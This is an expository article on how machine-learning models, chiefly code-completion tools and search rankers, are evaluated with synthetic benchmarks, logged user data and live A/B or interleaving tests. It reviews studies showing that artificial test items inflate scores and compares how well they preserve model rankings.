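# Synthetic Benchmarks and Real User Data in the Evaluation of Machine-Learning Models

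## Offline scores, logged data and live tests

Evaluation in machine learning means measuring how well a trained model does the job its developers built it for. Most published measurements come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test items with known answers that anyone can use to score and compare models. Researchers often write these items themselves or generate them with a program. A company that already has users can also turn records of what those users did into test items, or give a new model to some of them and see what changes. These three methods may rank the same models differently.

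Offline evaluation means scoring a model on stored items, with no user involved at the time. The items are synthetic if a researcher or a program made them, and logged data if they come from records of what real users asked, saw and did. In a live test, people use the model in their own work, and the evaluator measures their behaviour.

### One request, three evaluations

A single request for code completion can illustrate offline scores, logged data and live tests. A programmer types the first letters of a name, and the editor lists names that could go there. *All You Need Is Logs* (Bibaev, Golubev and colleagues, 2022) describes one such request at JetBrains, which makes the programming editors IntelliJ IDEA and PyCharm. The programmer types two letters, finds `setOut` second on the list, presses the down arrow once and selects it.

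Two programs produce that list. A static analyser, which reads the code without running it, collects the names that could legally stand at that point, and a ranker puts them in order. Bibaev and colleagues argue that analysers already find the candidates well, so the order is the part worth improving. Completing a single name is thus a ranking task, like ordering documents for a search query or a catalogue for one customer. Zhou, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Code Autocompletion with Transfer Learning*, frame it the same way for a ranker at Facebook, where the lists averaged 99.5 candidates in the programming language Hack and 26.3 in Python. Unlike in search, where several results can be useful in different degrees, a programmer usually wants exactly one name.

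The easiest test of a ranker on this request needs no programmer. The evaluator takes a finished file that contains `setOut`, deletes the name, has the ranker predict it from the remaining code, and checks the prediction against the deleted name. Hellendoorn, Proksch and colleagues, in *When Code Completion Fails*, describe this as the near-universal practice in research on completion tools, and they found the tools they tested far less accurate on real requests than such artificial ones suggest. Nobody had asked for help at the place where the name was deleted, and the code around it may look quite different from code still being written.

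A replay starts from the real request. For each request, the JetBrains log contains a random user number, the time, whether the list opened automatically or at the programmer's command, several numerical features of every suggestion, and how the request ended. To test a new ranker, the evaluator has it reorder the stored list and checks where `setOut` lands. It was originally second, so first place would be an improvement.

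A request at JetBrains can end in four ways: the programmer selects a name from the list, types out in full a name that was on the list, types a name that was not on it, or cancels. The replay uses only requests that end in the first two ways, because only those leave a known correct answer among the candidates. Bibaev and colleagues also count the chosen name as correct in earlier lists from the same request, such as the one shown after a single letter, where it may have ranked lower. Their test set held 72,131 requests from 2,086 people, none of whom had contributed to the training data a week before.

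In the live test, the new ranker runs in the editor, and the next programmer who types those two letters sees the names in the new order. The programmer may, for example, select the first name or ignore the list and keep typing. Neither the hole nor the replay contains that reaction. JetBrains ran its test with 231 users on the old ranking rules and 246 on the new model, and compared, among other things, how many characters each group had to type.

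### Scoring a ranked list

Three metrics recur in offline tests of rankers. Let *r* be the position of the correct item in the list. For a single request with one correct item, as Krichene and Rendle, in *On Sampled Metrics for Item Recommendation (Extended Abstract)*, write them out:

- Recall@k is 1 if *r* ≤ *k*, and 0 otherwise.
- The reciprocal rank is 1/*r*.
- NDCG (normalised discounted cumulative gain) is 1/log₂(*r* + 1).

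The evaluator averages each measure over all requests. The average reciprocal rank is called mean reciprocal rank (MRR), and the average Recall@k is the share of requests in which the correct item was among the first *k*. If `setOut` is the correct name and a ranker puts it third, Recall@1 is 0, Recall@3 is 1, the reciprocal rank is 1/3, and NDCG is 1/log₂(4) = 0.5.

| Position of the correct item | Recall@3 | Reciprocal rank | NDCG |
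|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.29 |

Where several items are relevant, as in search, the evaluator divides each item's relevance grade by log₂(position + 1), adds up the results, and divides the sum by the total for a perfect ordering. A perfect list therefore scores 1. Some teams also count only the top few results. Zhou and colleagues, for example, report MRR@3, which gives no credit for a correct name below third place.

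The choice among these metrics is a judgement about how people read lists, and it can change which ranker scores best. Suppose one ranker puts the correct name first for one request and tenth for another, while a second ranker puts it second and third. The first ranker has the higher MRR (0.55 against 0.42), but the second has the higher Recall@3 (1.0 against 0.5). Krichene and Rendle give a similar toy comparison, in which the recommender with the best NDCG loses on a metric that gives as much credit for moving an item from position 101 to 100 as from 2 to 1.

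Newer completion tools fit this scheme less well because they generate whole lines or blocks with a language model instead of ordering a list of names. Semenkin, Bibaev and colleagues (2024) explain in *Full Line Code Completion* that the editor usually shows only one such suggestion, in grey after the cursor, so there is no list in which to rank the right answer. Offline, they measure how often the suggestion matches the rest of the line exactly and what share of its characters match. GitHub's *The road to better completions* describes checking suggestions from its coding assistant, Copilot, by inserting them, building the program and running its tests.

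Such tools must also avoid making unneeded suggestions. VS Code (2026), the team behind Microsoft's code editor, built a test set for a model that predicts which line a programmer will edit next, and deliberately included many cases where the correct prediction was to stay on the current line.

### What a live test counts

The standard live test is the A/B test, in which the evaluator randomly assigns users to the old or new version and compares the two groups' behaviour. Because assignment is random, the groups differ on average only in the version they use, so the evaluator can conclude that the new version caused any difference in behaviour. Zhou and colleagues assigned thousands of Facebook programmers this way and counted how many suggestions each accepted per day, continuing each test until the difference reached 95% statistical significance.

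For completion tools, the most common metric is the acceptance rate, the share of shown suggestions that the user accepts. It is easy to compute, but also easy to raise without making the tool more useful. GitHub optimised the original Copilot for it and later concluded that this could favour many short, simple suggestions, so it now also counts the accepted characters that stay in the code. Semenkin and colleagues prefer the share of all newly written code that came from completion, partly because it can be compared between tools that offer a list of names and tools that show a line of grey text.

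Interleaving is a live test that merges the lists from two rankers, shows every user the merged list and counts which ranker's items people choose. *Harnessing the Power of Interleaving and Counterfactual Evaluation for Airbnb Search Ranking* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from the accommodation site. The old ranker returns a, b, c, d, e and the new one returns b, c, a, f, g. A coin flip decides which ranker goes first. In this case the old ranker does and contributes a, then the new one contributes b. Both would contribute c next, so c is added without credit to either. Then the old ranker adds d and the new one adds f, because its first three items are already in the list. The guest sees a, b, c, d, f. A booking of f counts for the new ranker, a booking of d for the old one, and a booking of c for neither. Since the same person judges both rankers at once, differences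 between people add less noise, and the test needs less traffic than an A/B test. Interleaving requires two lists to merge, so it can't be used for a tool that shows a single suggestion.

### Inputs, labels and outcomes

An offline test can depart from real use in what it asks, in what it counts as right, and in what the user gains.

The difference in inputs is easiest to see in code. GitHub first tried to train a model to predict a programmer's next edit using pull requests, the finished changes that programmers submit for review. The model tended not to edit unfinished code. Pull requests contain the final state of a change but not the order of the edits that produced it. They also omit abandoned attempts and include almost no cases where the code should be left alone. GitHub was describing training data, but test items taken from finished code would have the same gaps.

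Labels differ because a person or a rule has to decide which answer is correct. When a name is deleted from finished code, the correct answer is the deleted name, even if another name would have worked. In a replay, it is the name the programmer chose, and the programmer could choose only from what the old ranker had shown. In the JetBrains work, when a programmer types out in full a name that was on the list, the name counts as a correct answer to learn from in the offline test, but in the live test the same event counts as something the new ranker should make rarer. Bibaev and colleagues list the right treatment of these cases as an open question.

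MRR and Recall@k weigh every request equally, so they don't measure how much a correct suggestion helps the person who gets it. In the programming logs that Hellendoorn and colleagues studied, 90% of completions took less than 3.76 seconds, and the slowest 10% took up more than half of all the time spent on completion. A ranker that improved only on the quick completions could gain a good deal of accuracy and save hardly any time. At Airbnb the outcome that matters is a booking, and Zhang and colleagues report that NDCG and the booking rate are often inconsistent.

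Logged data brings the inputs much closer to real use but only partly helps with labels. The difference in outcomes remains, because no user ever responds to the new order.

### Score level, order and size of gain

A benchmark can disagree with real use in several ways, some of them harmless. Offline scores and a second set of measurements can differ in score level, in order (which model is better) and in size of gain (how much better it is). The invented figures below give the MRR of two rankers, X and Y, on a synthetic benchmark and on logged requests in three cases.

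| | X | Y | Gain of X over Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic benchmark | 0.80 | 0.70 | +0.10 |
| Logged requests, case 1 | 0.60 | 0.50 | +0.10 |
| Logged requests, case 2 | 0.52 | 0.50 | +0.02 |
| Logged requests, case 3 | 0.45 | 0.50 | −0.05 |

The benchmark overstates both scores in every case. In case 1 this does not harm a team that only has to choose between X and Y, since X is better by the same margin. In case 2 the team still chooses correctly but expects five times the improvement it will get, which matters if X is slower or costs more to run. The benchmark leads to the wrong choice only in case 3. So evidence that a benchmark inflates scores does not, by itself, show whether it is useful for choosing models.

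Offline scores and live-test results usually cannot be compared directly because they are in different units, such as MRR and accepted suggestions per day. The order in which they rank the models can be compared and, with some care, so can the percentage gains. A simple summary of how well the rankings match is directional agreement, the share of model pairs in which the same model wins both offline and in the live test.

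*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) describes a new test set for ImageNet, the best-known benchmark in image recognition, and rescores existing models on it. On one version of the new set, the top thirteen models from the old test each lost between 0.5 and 1.0 percentage points of top-5 accuracy (another name for Recall@5), but none moved more than one place in the ranking. The gap between the models that had ranked first and thirteenth on the old test grew slightly, from 1.6 points to 1.9.

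*ImageNot* (2024) tested models on a dataset deliberately made to differ from ImageNet, and they still ranked in the same order. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) uses evidence like this to argue that a benchmark such as ImageNet gives stronger support for claims about which model is better than for claims about the error rate to expect on other data.

These results are encouraging, but each study compares one offline test with another, and neither test involved users. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, an essay from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, adds that the stability does not extend to benchmarks that combine many tasks into one ranking of language models, where adding a few weak models can reorder the leaders.

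### Why developers test offline first

A live test comes closest to what developers want to know, but they also use offline tests, in large part because those are faster. At Airbnb an offline test takes one or two hours, while an A/B test takes weeks. According to Zhang and colleagues, reliable differences take a long time to show because guests travel about twice a year, may search for several days before they book, and respond only slightly to any one change in a mature ranker. GitHub trains dozens of candidate models a month and could hardly run a trial of that length for each.

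Offline tests are also repeatable. Semenkin and colleagues use the same code repositories, files and cursor positions for every run, so a change in the score reflects a change in the software. In *Challenges and Limitations in the Offline and Online Evaluation of Recommender Systems*, Gomez-Uribe of Netflix calls measurements on users "noisy, slow, non-repeatable" and notes that academic researchers often cannot run large user experiments.

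Synthetic items also have a privacy advantage over logged ones. Bibaev and colleagues point out that some privacy laws may treat a user's code itself as identifying information, so their log holds numerical features of the suggestions and no code. Nobody can use such a log to test a model that needs to read the code. Synthetic items made by removing part of a public file avoid this problem.

A live test exposes real people to a system that may be worse than the one they have. *Theoretical Analysis on the Efficiency of Interleaved Comparisons* (2023) gives this as a drawback of long A/B tests in particular. Companies therefore tend to use offline scores to decide which models to test live. GitHub's candidate models for next-edit prediction must pass offline tests before its own engineers try them, and only the most promising reach an A/B test. If a weak model scores well offline, the A/B test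 will probably reveal it after some weeks. But a good model that scores badly offline never reaches users, so the company has no way of finding out what it missed.

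## Code completion models scored on artificial and on logged requests

Teams that use artificial tests to choose which models to release need to know how misleading those tests can be. The most direct check is to score the same model on gaps that a program has cut in code and on requests that programmers really made, so that any difference in score comes from the test items. Three such studies of code completion appeared between 2016 and 2024, and in all three the models did worse on the real requests, in some cases by half. There is much less evidence on whether artificial tests also favour the wrong model.

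Artificial completion requests, made by removing code from finished programs, differ from real requests in both their location and the code around them. The 2016 study isolated the effect of the surrounding code being unfinished, and the 2019 study isolated the effect of choosing locations at random.

### Code that is still changing

*Evaluating the evaluations of code recommender systems* (Proksch, Amann and colleagues, 2016) uses 7,157 real queries extracted from 6,189 development histories, which were captured in programmers' editors. According to Proksch's doctoral thesis, *Enriched Event Streams* (Technical University of Darmstadt, 2017), a plugin for Visual Studio, Microsoft's development environment, saved a copy of the code each time the completion list opened. Each history follows the use of one kind of object inside one method and contains 4.6 copies on average.

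The tool under test suggests which methods to call on an object. It bases its suggestions on the methods the code already calls on that object, how the code created the object, and which method the programmer is writing. It learned from 360 open-source projects which calls usually go together.

For each real query, the tool received one of the saved copies. The correct answer was the method calls that appeared in the last copy in the history but not in the one the tool received. Of the 23,746 queries this produced, Proksch dropped 6,218 in which the programmer had only deleted calls and 10,371 in which nothing had changed, leaving 7,157.

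The artificial queries came only from the final version of the code, because researchers who download finished code have only that version. The "linear" strategy keeps the first calls in a method and removes the later ones, as if people wrote code from top to bottom. The "random" strategy removes calls at random and averages the results. In an example from the thesis, a programmer creates an object with `new T()` and calls `m1`, `mX` and `mY` on it. In the final version, the programmer has switched to `T.Create()`, deleted `mX` and `mY`, and added `m2` above `m1`.

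| Query | How the code creates the object | Calls the tool can see | Call it should suggest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | `T.Create()` | `m2` | `m1` |
| Random | `T.Create()` | `m1` in one query, `m2` in another | the missing one each time |
| Corrected | `T.Create()` | `m1` | `m2` |
| Real | `new T()` | `m1`, `mX`, `mY` | `m2` |

The corrected query, called "real*" in the thesis, is a control. It has the same missing call as the real query but includes the corrections the programmer made later, so the difference between the two scores measures only the effect of unfinished code.

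Proksch scored each list of suggestions with F1, which combines the share of suggested methods that were correct with the share of missing methods that the tool found. The average was 46.6% for linear and corrected queries and 48.2% for random ones. For real queries, the average is about 34.5% when the thesis's figure for each kind of query is weighted by the number of queries of that kind. The artificial tests overstated the score by more than a third.

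Most of the loss comes from a minority of the queries.

| What the programmer later changed | Queries | F1, corrected | F1, real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing written yet | 3,612 | 60.2% | 53.0% |
| Nothing changed | 794 | 21.4% | 21.4% |
| Deleted some calls | 1,173 | 29.0% | 25.9% |
| Created the object differently | 249 | 38.8% | 24.1% |
| Both deleted calls and created the object differently | 1,329 | 40.9% | 1.9% |

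The last row contains less than a fifth of the queries but accounts for about three fifths of the 12-point gap. In these cases, the tool tried to continue an approach that the programmer later abandoned, so the attempt does not appear in the finished code.

The artificial strategies also gave different scores in particular situations. Where one call was present and one was missing, linear queries scored 15.0%, random ones 29.9% and real ones 12.0%, so a researcher could double the reported score by choosing one common strategy over another. Proksch suspects that some methods are harder to predict than others and that programmers tend to add those last. The strategies gave similar scores across all queries, and none was consistently the most realistic. Proksch suggests imitating the changes, for example by deleting or altering the object's creation in some of the artificial queries.

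The exact size of the gap is uncertain for several reasons. The data came from 56 users, but four of them supplied about 62% of the original 23,746 queries, and Proksch alone supplied 20.6%. The 27 industrial developers supplied only 13%. Treating the final code as the correct answer is also debatable, since a programmer may not have wanted that code at the time of the query. In a preliminary experiment, the average score was 41.4% when the last saved copy counted as correct and 38.4% when the next copy did. Most importantly, the study used only one tool, so although it is good evidence that artificial queries inflate scores, it can't show whether they rank competing tools in the wrong order.

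### Names that programmers ask for

Hellendoorn and colleagues, including Proksch, an author of the earlier study, used data from the same plugin, so the two studies may share some developers. Their log contained nearly 200,000 completion events from 86 developers. About 56% ended when the developer typed more characters, which narrowed the list, and the developer cancelled another 20%. The remaining 24%, or roughly 48,000, ended with the developer applying a suggestion, and only these have a known correct answer.

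Many of the 48,000 were also unusable. In about 53%, the plugin had not recorded where in the file the completion occurred, and in 32% it had stored a generic placeholder instead of the chosen name. Removing these two overlapping groups left 15,245 completions by 66 developers, less than 8% of the events.

The surviving requests are not a fair sample of what programmers wanted, because Visual Studio had answered all of them successfully. The cancelled requests presumably include cases where it had nothing useful to offer. The researchers' models tended to do well on the same requests as Visual Studio's ranking, so the missing requests are unlikely to be much easier for them. If anything, the scores on real requests are probably too high.

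For comparison, the researchers took the same saved files and removed a different token (the smallest unit of code, such as a name, bracket or keyword) at random. They repeated this ten times and averaged the results. Both tests used the same half-written files, so unfinished code can't explain a difference in score in this study.

Random holes mostly landed on things that nobody asks for. More than two thirds fell on punctuation, keywords and numbers, whereas every real request was for an identifier, meaning a name that refers to something such as a variable or a method. The two sets still differed when the researchers counted only identifiers:

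- Method calls dominated the real requests, and calls to library methods were about twice as common there as among the random holes.
- Random holes fell more often on local variables and class names.
- About 12% of the randomly chosen identifiers had simple built-in types, such as a number or a piece of text. Programmers almost never asked for help with these, probably because the names are short.

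The two sets matched in one respect, with about half of the identifiers in each belonging to the programmer's own project rather than a library. Calls to methods in the same project made up more than a quarter of the real requests, but many tools of the time could only suggest methods from public libraries.

The researchers tested an n-gram model, which predicts the next token from the previous five by counting which sequences occurred in its training code. The static version uses only the training code, while the dynamic version also counts sequences in the open file, in other files the developer has edited and in the developer's previous completions. The researchers also tested static and dynamic versions of a recurrent neural network (RNN), which reads the tokens in order. The last model, BMN#, compares the types and method calls around the cursor with examples from the training code.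 The table gives the models' results on the real requests, with MRR as a percentage.

| Model | MRR | Correct name first | Correct name in first five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static n-gram | 14.9% | 11.4% | 19.0% |
| Dynamic n-gram | 43.5% | 32.7% | 56.5% |
| Static RNN | 21.5% | 17.5% | 26.0% |
| Dynamic RNN | 22.2% | 18.2% | 26.7% |
| BMN#, on the 14% of requests it can handle | 40.7% | 30.7% | 54.6% |

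The neural network did poorly because almost half of the requested names had not occurred in its training code, and it could not learn new words. The dynamic n-gram model could learn these names from the open file.

BMN# shows how the choice of requests can decide which model looks best. On the requests it could handle, it beat the n-gram model (38.0%) and the neural network (37.0%). It would probably rank first on a benchmark made only of calls to public libraries, but it could not correctly complete any calls to methods in the programmer's own project. If its unanswered requests counted as failures, its MRR over all 15,245 requests would be about 5.7%.

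### How much of the gap comes from the mix of tokens

The dynamic n-gram model had an MRR of 67.4% on artificial identifiers and 43.5% on real requests. The static model's MRR was similar on both, at 15.8% and 14.9%. A benchmark that removed tokens of any type, not only identifiers, would have given both models even higher scores. Hellendoorn and colleagues report the share of each token type among their randomly removed tokens and both models' scores on each type, which is enough to calculate the increase.

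| Token type | Share of random holes | Static n-gram MRR | Dynamic n-gram MRR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Punctuation | 57.1% | 61.0% | 89.6% |
| Identifiers | 32.1% | 15.8% | 67.4% |
| Keywords | 10.8% | 45.4% | 72.9% |
| Numbers | 0.5% | 48.5% | 82.1% |

The dynamic model's score over all tokens is the average of its four scores, weighted by share:

0.571 × 89.6 + 0.321 × 67.4 + 0.108 × 72.9 + 0.005 × 82.1 ≈ 81.1

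The published shares add up to 100.5%, and correcting for that gives 80.7%. The paper's text gives slightly different shares from its table for identifiers (30.4%) and numbers (1.8%), but using them also gives about 81%. The same calculation for the static model gives about 45%.

| Test items | Static n-gram | Dynamic n-gram |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial, all tokens | about 45% | about 81% |
| Artificial, identifiers only | 15.8% | 67.4% |
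| Real requests | 14.9% | 43.5% |

The dynamic model scores about 13 points lower on identifiers than on all tokens. This drop comes from the mix of tokens, since over half of the holes were punctuation, which is easy to predict and which nobody requests. The model scores another 24 points lower on real requests than on artificial identifiers. The mix plays no part in this second drop, because both sets consist entirely of identifiers. The mix therefore accounts for about a third of the dynamic model's total drop, and for 29 points of the static model's 30-point drop.

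A test designer can easily remove the first part by testing only identifiers, as most researchers already did. The remaining 24 points are harder to remove. Hellendoorn and colleagues advise against relying on sampling method calls, variables and other identifiers in the proportions that programmers request them, because the same kind of identifier was harder to predict when a programmer had asked for it. Method calls were more than twice as easy for the dynamic model in the artificial data as in the real requests. Even the identifiers right next to the requested one were easier to predict, on average, than the requested one itself.

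It is not certain why only the dynamic model fell so far. That model gains most from names that already occur in the open file, and a name removed at random from a file will often occur elsewhere in it. A programmer who asks for completions may instead be looking for a name not yet used there. Consistent with this, the developers had typed no letters when they asked for help with more than half of the method calls, compared with 6% for local variables, which suggests that they often did not know the method's name. The static model ignores the open file, so it did not benefit from repeated names on the artificial requests.

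The dynamic model was better than the static one on both kinds of data, so the artificial test would have led to the right choice. But the dynamic model's lead was about 52 points on the artificial test and about 29 on real requests. A team that relied on the artificial test to weigh the cost of running the dynamic model would have expected nearly twice the benefit it could get.

### The requests that take longest

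The difference in difficulty matters more because a few slow completions take up most of the developers' time. On completions that took longer than about three seconds, the dynamic model's MRR fell by more than half, to 19%. The neural network scored 11% on these completions, and BMN# scored 24%, though only on the few requests it could handle.

The median completion took less than a second. Hellendoorn and colleagues think that developers make these quick requests mainly to save typing. Method calls took 2.6 seconds on average, compared with about one second for local variables. Calls to methods in the same project or in third-party libraries made up 46% of completions and 60% of the time spent on them. Artificial requests have no duration, so an artificial test can't give extra weight to the requests that slow developers down.

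A completion that took a long time was not necessarily hard, since the developer may have been distracted, and the log does not record the reason. The researchers fitted a statistical model to the durations, using everything they could readily measure about each request, and it explained only 26% to 31% of the variation. The largest single factor was which developer made the request. Still, the dynamic model's accuracy fell steadily as duration rose, with a correlation of −0.92, and a few distracted developers are unlikely to have produced such a regular pattern.

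### Whether the order of the models survives

Both studies tested tools that complete a single name or method call. Izadi, Katzy and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models for Code Completion*, made the same comparison for language models that complete a line. They also ran several models on the same real requests, so theirs is the only one of the three studies to compare a full ranking of models on both kinds of data.

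The researchers built Code4Me, a free extension for JetBrains' editors and VS Code, and 1,203 people used it between June 2022 and July 2023. The extension requested a suggestion when the user pressed a key or typed one of a fixed set of triggers, such as `return`, an equals sign or an opening bracket. Three publicly available models, InCoder, UniXcoder and CodeGPT, each completed the line. The extension showed their suggestions in the editor's normal list, in random order and with the same logo, so users could not tell which model had produced each one. The researchers analysed over 600,000 valid completions in twelve programming languages.

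When a programmer is writing new code, there is no deleted text to serve as the correct answer, so the extension waited 30 seconds and used whatever the line contained by then. The researchers compared each suggestion with that line using ROUGE-L, a measure of text similarity that finds the longest series of tokens appearing in the same order in both texts and calculates F1 from it. Suppose a suggestion has four tokens, the final line has five, and three match in order. Three quarters of the suggestion matches the line and three fifths of the line is covered, which gives a ROUGE-L of about 67 out of 100.

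The offline test used files from an existing collection in twelve languages, excluding projects that the models might have seen in training. To imitate the moments when Code4Me makes a request, the researchers cut each line off either at a random space or just after a trigger. Each method gave about 9,300 items.

| | Real requests | Offline items |
|---|---|---|
| InCoder | never above 40 in any language | above 60 in its best language |
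| UniXcoder and CodeGPT | above 30 in only two languages | above 30 in every language |

Both offline sets overstated the scores by a wide margin. Starting completions at a trigger instead of a random space made little difference, although 83.4% of real requests came automatically from triggers. Choosing a realistic position does not help much if the surrounding file is complete.

The overall ranking was the same offline and on real requests, with InCoder first, UniXcoder second and CodeGPT third. Izadi and colleagues conclude from this that offline evaluation still has value. However, the models' results for particular languages and after particular triggers did not always match. After `return`, for example, InCoder was clearly ahead on real requests, but the three models were close together offline. All three did very well after the symbol `>` offline but not in real use.

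This is encouraging but limited evidence. Three models form only three pairs, and a random ordering would be entirely right one time in six. InCoder was also easy to identify as the best model. It had more varied training data and could use the code after the cursor as well as before it, while the other two could use only the code before it. A benchmark is more useful if it can separate nearly equal models, and this experiment doesn't test that.

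Izadi and colleagues give several explanations for the gap in score level. Offline files are complete and so offer more helpful context than a file that someone is still writing. Files in a curated collection may also be better written than an average programmer's work in progress. The researchers read through 1,690 real requests by hand to see what else went wrong:

- In only 48% did the programmer want the rest of an otherwise empty line. In the others there was already code to the right of the cursor, and in about 21% a correct suggestion would have had to change that code.
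- Many requests came in the middle of a word or an operator. A programmer who has typed one of the two equals signs in a comparison presents the model with something it rarely saw in training, and in one case all three models continued it as an assignment.
- Some requests contained spelling mistakes, or came so early in a file that the model had little to go on.

About 24% of the failures the researchers labelled came from this kind of mismatch between how people used the models and what the models had learned to do. About 66% were model errors, most often a wrong variable or function name.

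Part of the gap may not come from the models. The 30-second line is an imperfect reference answer, since the programmer may not have finished the line by then or may have changed their mind. Users also rejected some suggestions that exactly matched what they went on to write. The real requests came from other people's projects and had a different mix of languages, with Kotlin in place of the offline set's Ruby. The fall from over 60 to under 40 therefore combines real difficulty with differences in the reference answers and the sample. Unlike the 2016 study, this experiment can't separate these effects.

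Scores also depend on which requests are kept. ROUGE-L scores were mostly between 20 and 40 over all valid requests, but mostly between 50 and 80 over the suggestions that users accepted. Some of this difference is automatic, because an accepted suggestion becomes part of the line used as the answer. A company that stored only accepted suggestions and tested its models on them would get scores about as inflated as the artificial ones.

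### Real code without real requests

Newer benchmarks are often presented as realistic. This may mean that the code is real or that the types of task come from usage records, even if no item is an actual user request.

Rahman, Khatoonabadi and Shihab (2025), in *Beyond Synthetic Benchmarks*, built RealClassEval from 400 classes (units of code that group data with the methods that work on it) in open-source Python projects. Seven models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3, had to complete each class from an outline giving its method names and descriptions. Their code passed 25% to 34% of the tests, compared with 84% to 89% on ClassEval, an older benchmark of 100 hand-written classes. Classes from projects created after the models' training ended were about as hard as older ones, so the low scores probably don't depend on whether the models had already seen the code.

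The size of this gap is hard to interpret, because the two benchmarks differ in more than the realism of their code. The tests for the real classes, generated by a program called Pynguin, reached only 58.7% of the code's branches, against 93.2% for ClassEval. They also treated whatever the original class did as correct, including details that a model could not always infer from the outline. The gap remained large after Rahman and colleagues controlled for test coverage and for how much each class depended on other code. However, they could not rule out that the models failed because they were shown none of the project each class came from, which a coding assistant usually sees. The result shows that hand-written exercises can be much easier than code from actual projects, but no one had asked for any of the 400 classes, so they may be as far from what people request as the exercises are.

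For *DevBench*, Kumarappan, Golnari and colleagues (2026) sampled 50,000 interactions from Microsoft's records of over one billion interactions with code completion. They weighted the sample towards suggestions that users had rejected or heavily edited, and three researchers labelled 3,000 of the interactions by hand. From the labels they derived six categories of task, such as using a specialised library correctly or continuing a pattern. Three language models then wrote new items for each category, and human reviewers discarded unsuitable ones, most often because the code was too simple or too much like a textbook. The benchmark has 1,800 items, all of them synthetic, in categories drawn from real use.

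The best of nine models, GPT-5.5, solved 43.5% of the items, followed by DeepSeek V4 Pro with 43.3% and Claude Opus 4.7 with 40.5%. These numbers do not estimate how often the models would succeed for Microsoft's users, because the benchmark concentrates on cases that had caused trouble. It also gives equal weight to each language and category, so Python and JavaScript make up a third of the benchmark but about 55% of completions in the records. Kumarappan and colleagues describe it as a diagnostic tool, not a proportional sample.

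The weight given to each type of item can change which model scores higher. GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro are almost level overall, but DeepSeek does better on items that require working out the purpose of the surrounding code (55.5% against 37.6%) and worse on complex syntax (32.4% against 51.4%). If the purpose items counted twice, DeepSeek would lead by about 45% to 43%. If the syntax items counted twice, GPT-5.5 would lead by about 45% to 42%. The ranking also depends on the scoring method. When another language model rated each suggestion for relevance and helpfulness, Mistral Medium 3.5 received the highest rating, although it was sixth of nine on the functional tests. The benchmark does not show which of these rankings users would agree with.

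The older kind of test, which uses artificial requests, is still common. *Evaluating Package-Level Scoping Strategies for Repository-Level Code Completion in Pharo* (2026) describes a benchmark for the programming language Pharo in which a program shortens names in existing code to their first two to eight letters and checks whether the tool suggests the full name. The researchers call this standard practice but concede that "our benchmark is biased", partly because all their test cases come from existing code. The benchmark therefore never tests what happens when a programmer wants a class from a package that the current one does not yet use.

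The works differ in where the request, the surrounding code and the correct answer come from.

| Work | Source of the request | Surrounding code | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proksch | A programmer's editor | The code at that moment | Calls in the last saved copy |
| Hellendoorn and colleagues | A programmer who chose a suggestion | The code at that moment | The chosen name |
| Izadi and colleagues | A programmer's key press or typed trigger | The code at that moment | The line 30 seconds later |
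| Rahman and colleagues | A program | Only an outline, from a real project | Behaviour of the original class |
| Kumarappan and colleagues | A language model, guided by usage records | Written by the same model | Passing hidden tests |
| *Evaluating Package-Level Scoping Strategies for Repository-Level Code Completion in Pharo* | A program | Real, finished projects | The original name |

Only the first three use real requests, and the newest models they test are those in Code4Me, published by 2023. Current models are far stronger and may cope better with half-written code and typing errors, but they may equally have improved more on tidy exercises than on messy requests. None of the three newer works scores the same model on both artificial items and real requests, so they can't settle this. Microsoft has the records for such a comparison, including the code around each request and whether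 the user accepted the suggestion. Its researchers explain that privacy and compliance requirements prevent them from releasing or reusing users' code, which is why they had language models write the items.

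## Artificial queries, relevance labels and clicks in search evaluation

The code-completion studies offer little evidence on whether artificial requests rank models correctly. Search research offers more because dozens of teams submit systems to the same benchmarks.

A search benchmark, or test collection, has three parts: documents, queries, and relevance judgments, which are labels that grade how well a document answers a query. The evaluator runs each system on every query and scores its ranked lists against the labels with a metric such as NDCG. The best-known collections come from the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) organises. Teams submit their systems' ranked lists, and NIST's assessors label the top ten or twenty documents in each. Evaluators usually treat unlabelled documents as irrelevant.

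Search companies rarely share their logs, and assessors are expensive, so researchers have tried to generate each part of the evaluation data with programs. *GenTREC* (2025) used a language model to write the documents. Researchers more often generate the queries or the labels, and those who train rankers on clicks often simulate the clicks.

These studies usually report how well two rankings of systems match as Kendall's τ. For every pair of systems, the evaluator checks whether both rankings put the same one ahead, and then calculates

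τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

Kendall's τ is 1 for identical rankings, about 0 for unrelated ones, and −1 for reversed ones. If there are no ties, directional agreement, the share of pairs with the same winner in both rankings, is (1 + τ)/2, so a τ of 0.8 means that the rankings agree on 90% of pairs.

### Queries written by a language model

For *Synthetic Test Collections for Retrieval Evaluation*, Rahmani, Craswell and colleagues (2024) took 1,000 random passages from a large web collection and used GPT-4 to filter out those that made little sense on their own. GPT-4 and T5, a much smaller language model, then each wrote queries that the remaining passages would answer. Professional assessors reviewed 97 of these queries and kept 31, dropping those that looked unreasonable or had too few or too many relevant documents. The researchers combined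 the 31 queries with 51 real ones in a TREC collection from 2023 and compared 31 systems on the synthetic and the real queries.

| Synthetic test | τ with real queries and human labels | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic queries, human labels | 0.82 | 91% |
| Synthetic queries, GPT-4 labels | 0.86 | 93% |
| Synthetic queries, only the source passage counts as relevant | 0.16 | 58% |

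The order stayed mostly the same even when GPT-4 supplied both queries and labels. The difference between the first two rows is about ten of 465 pairs and is probably noise. The method in the third row takes the least work because it needs no labelling, but it is little better than chance. Assessors found more than 70 passages per synthetic query that were at least related to it, so a system could return several good answers and receive no credit for them.

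All types of system scored higher on the synthetic collection than on the real one, as also happened in code completion. The close agreement on the order of the systems is partly due to the assessors, who discarded two thirds of the generated queries. Rahmani and colleagues do not report how well two sets of real queries would have agreed, so it is hard to know how much of the remaining 7% to 9% disagreement comes from the queries being artificial.

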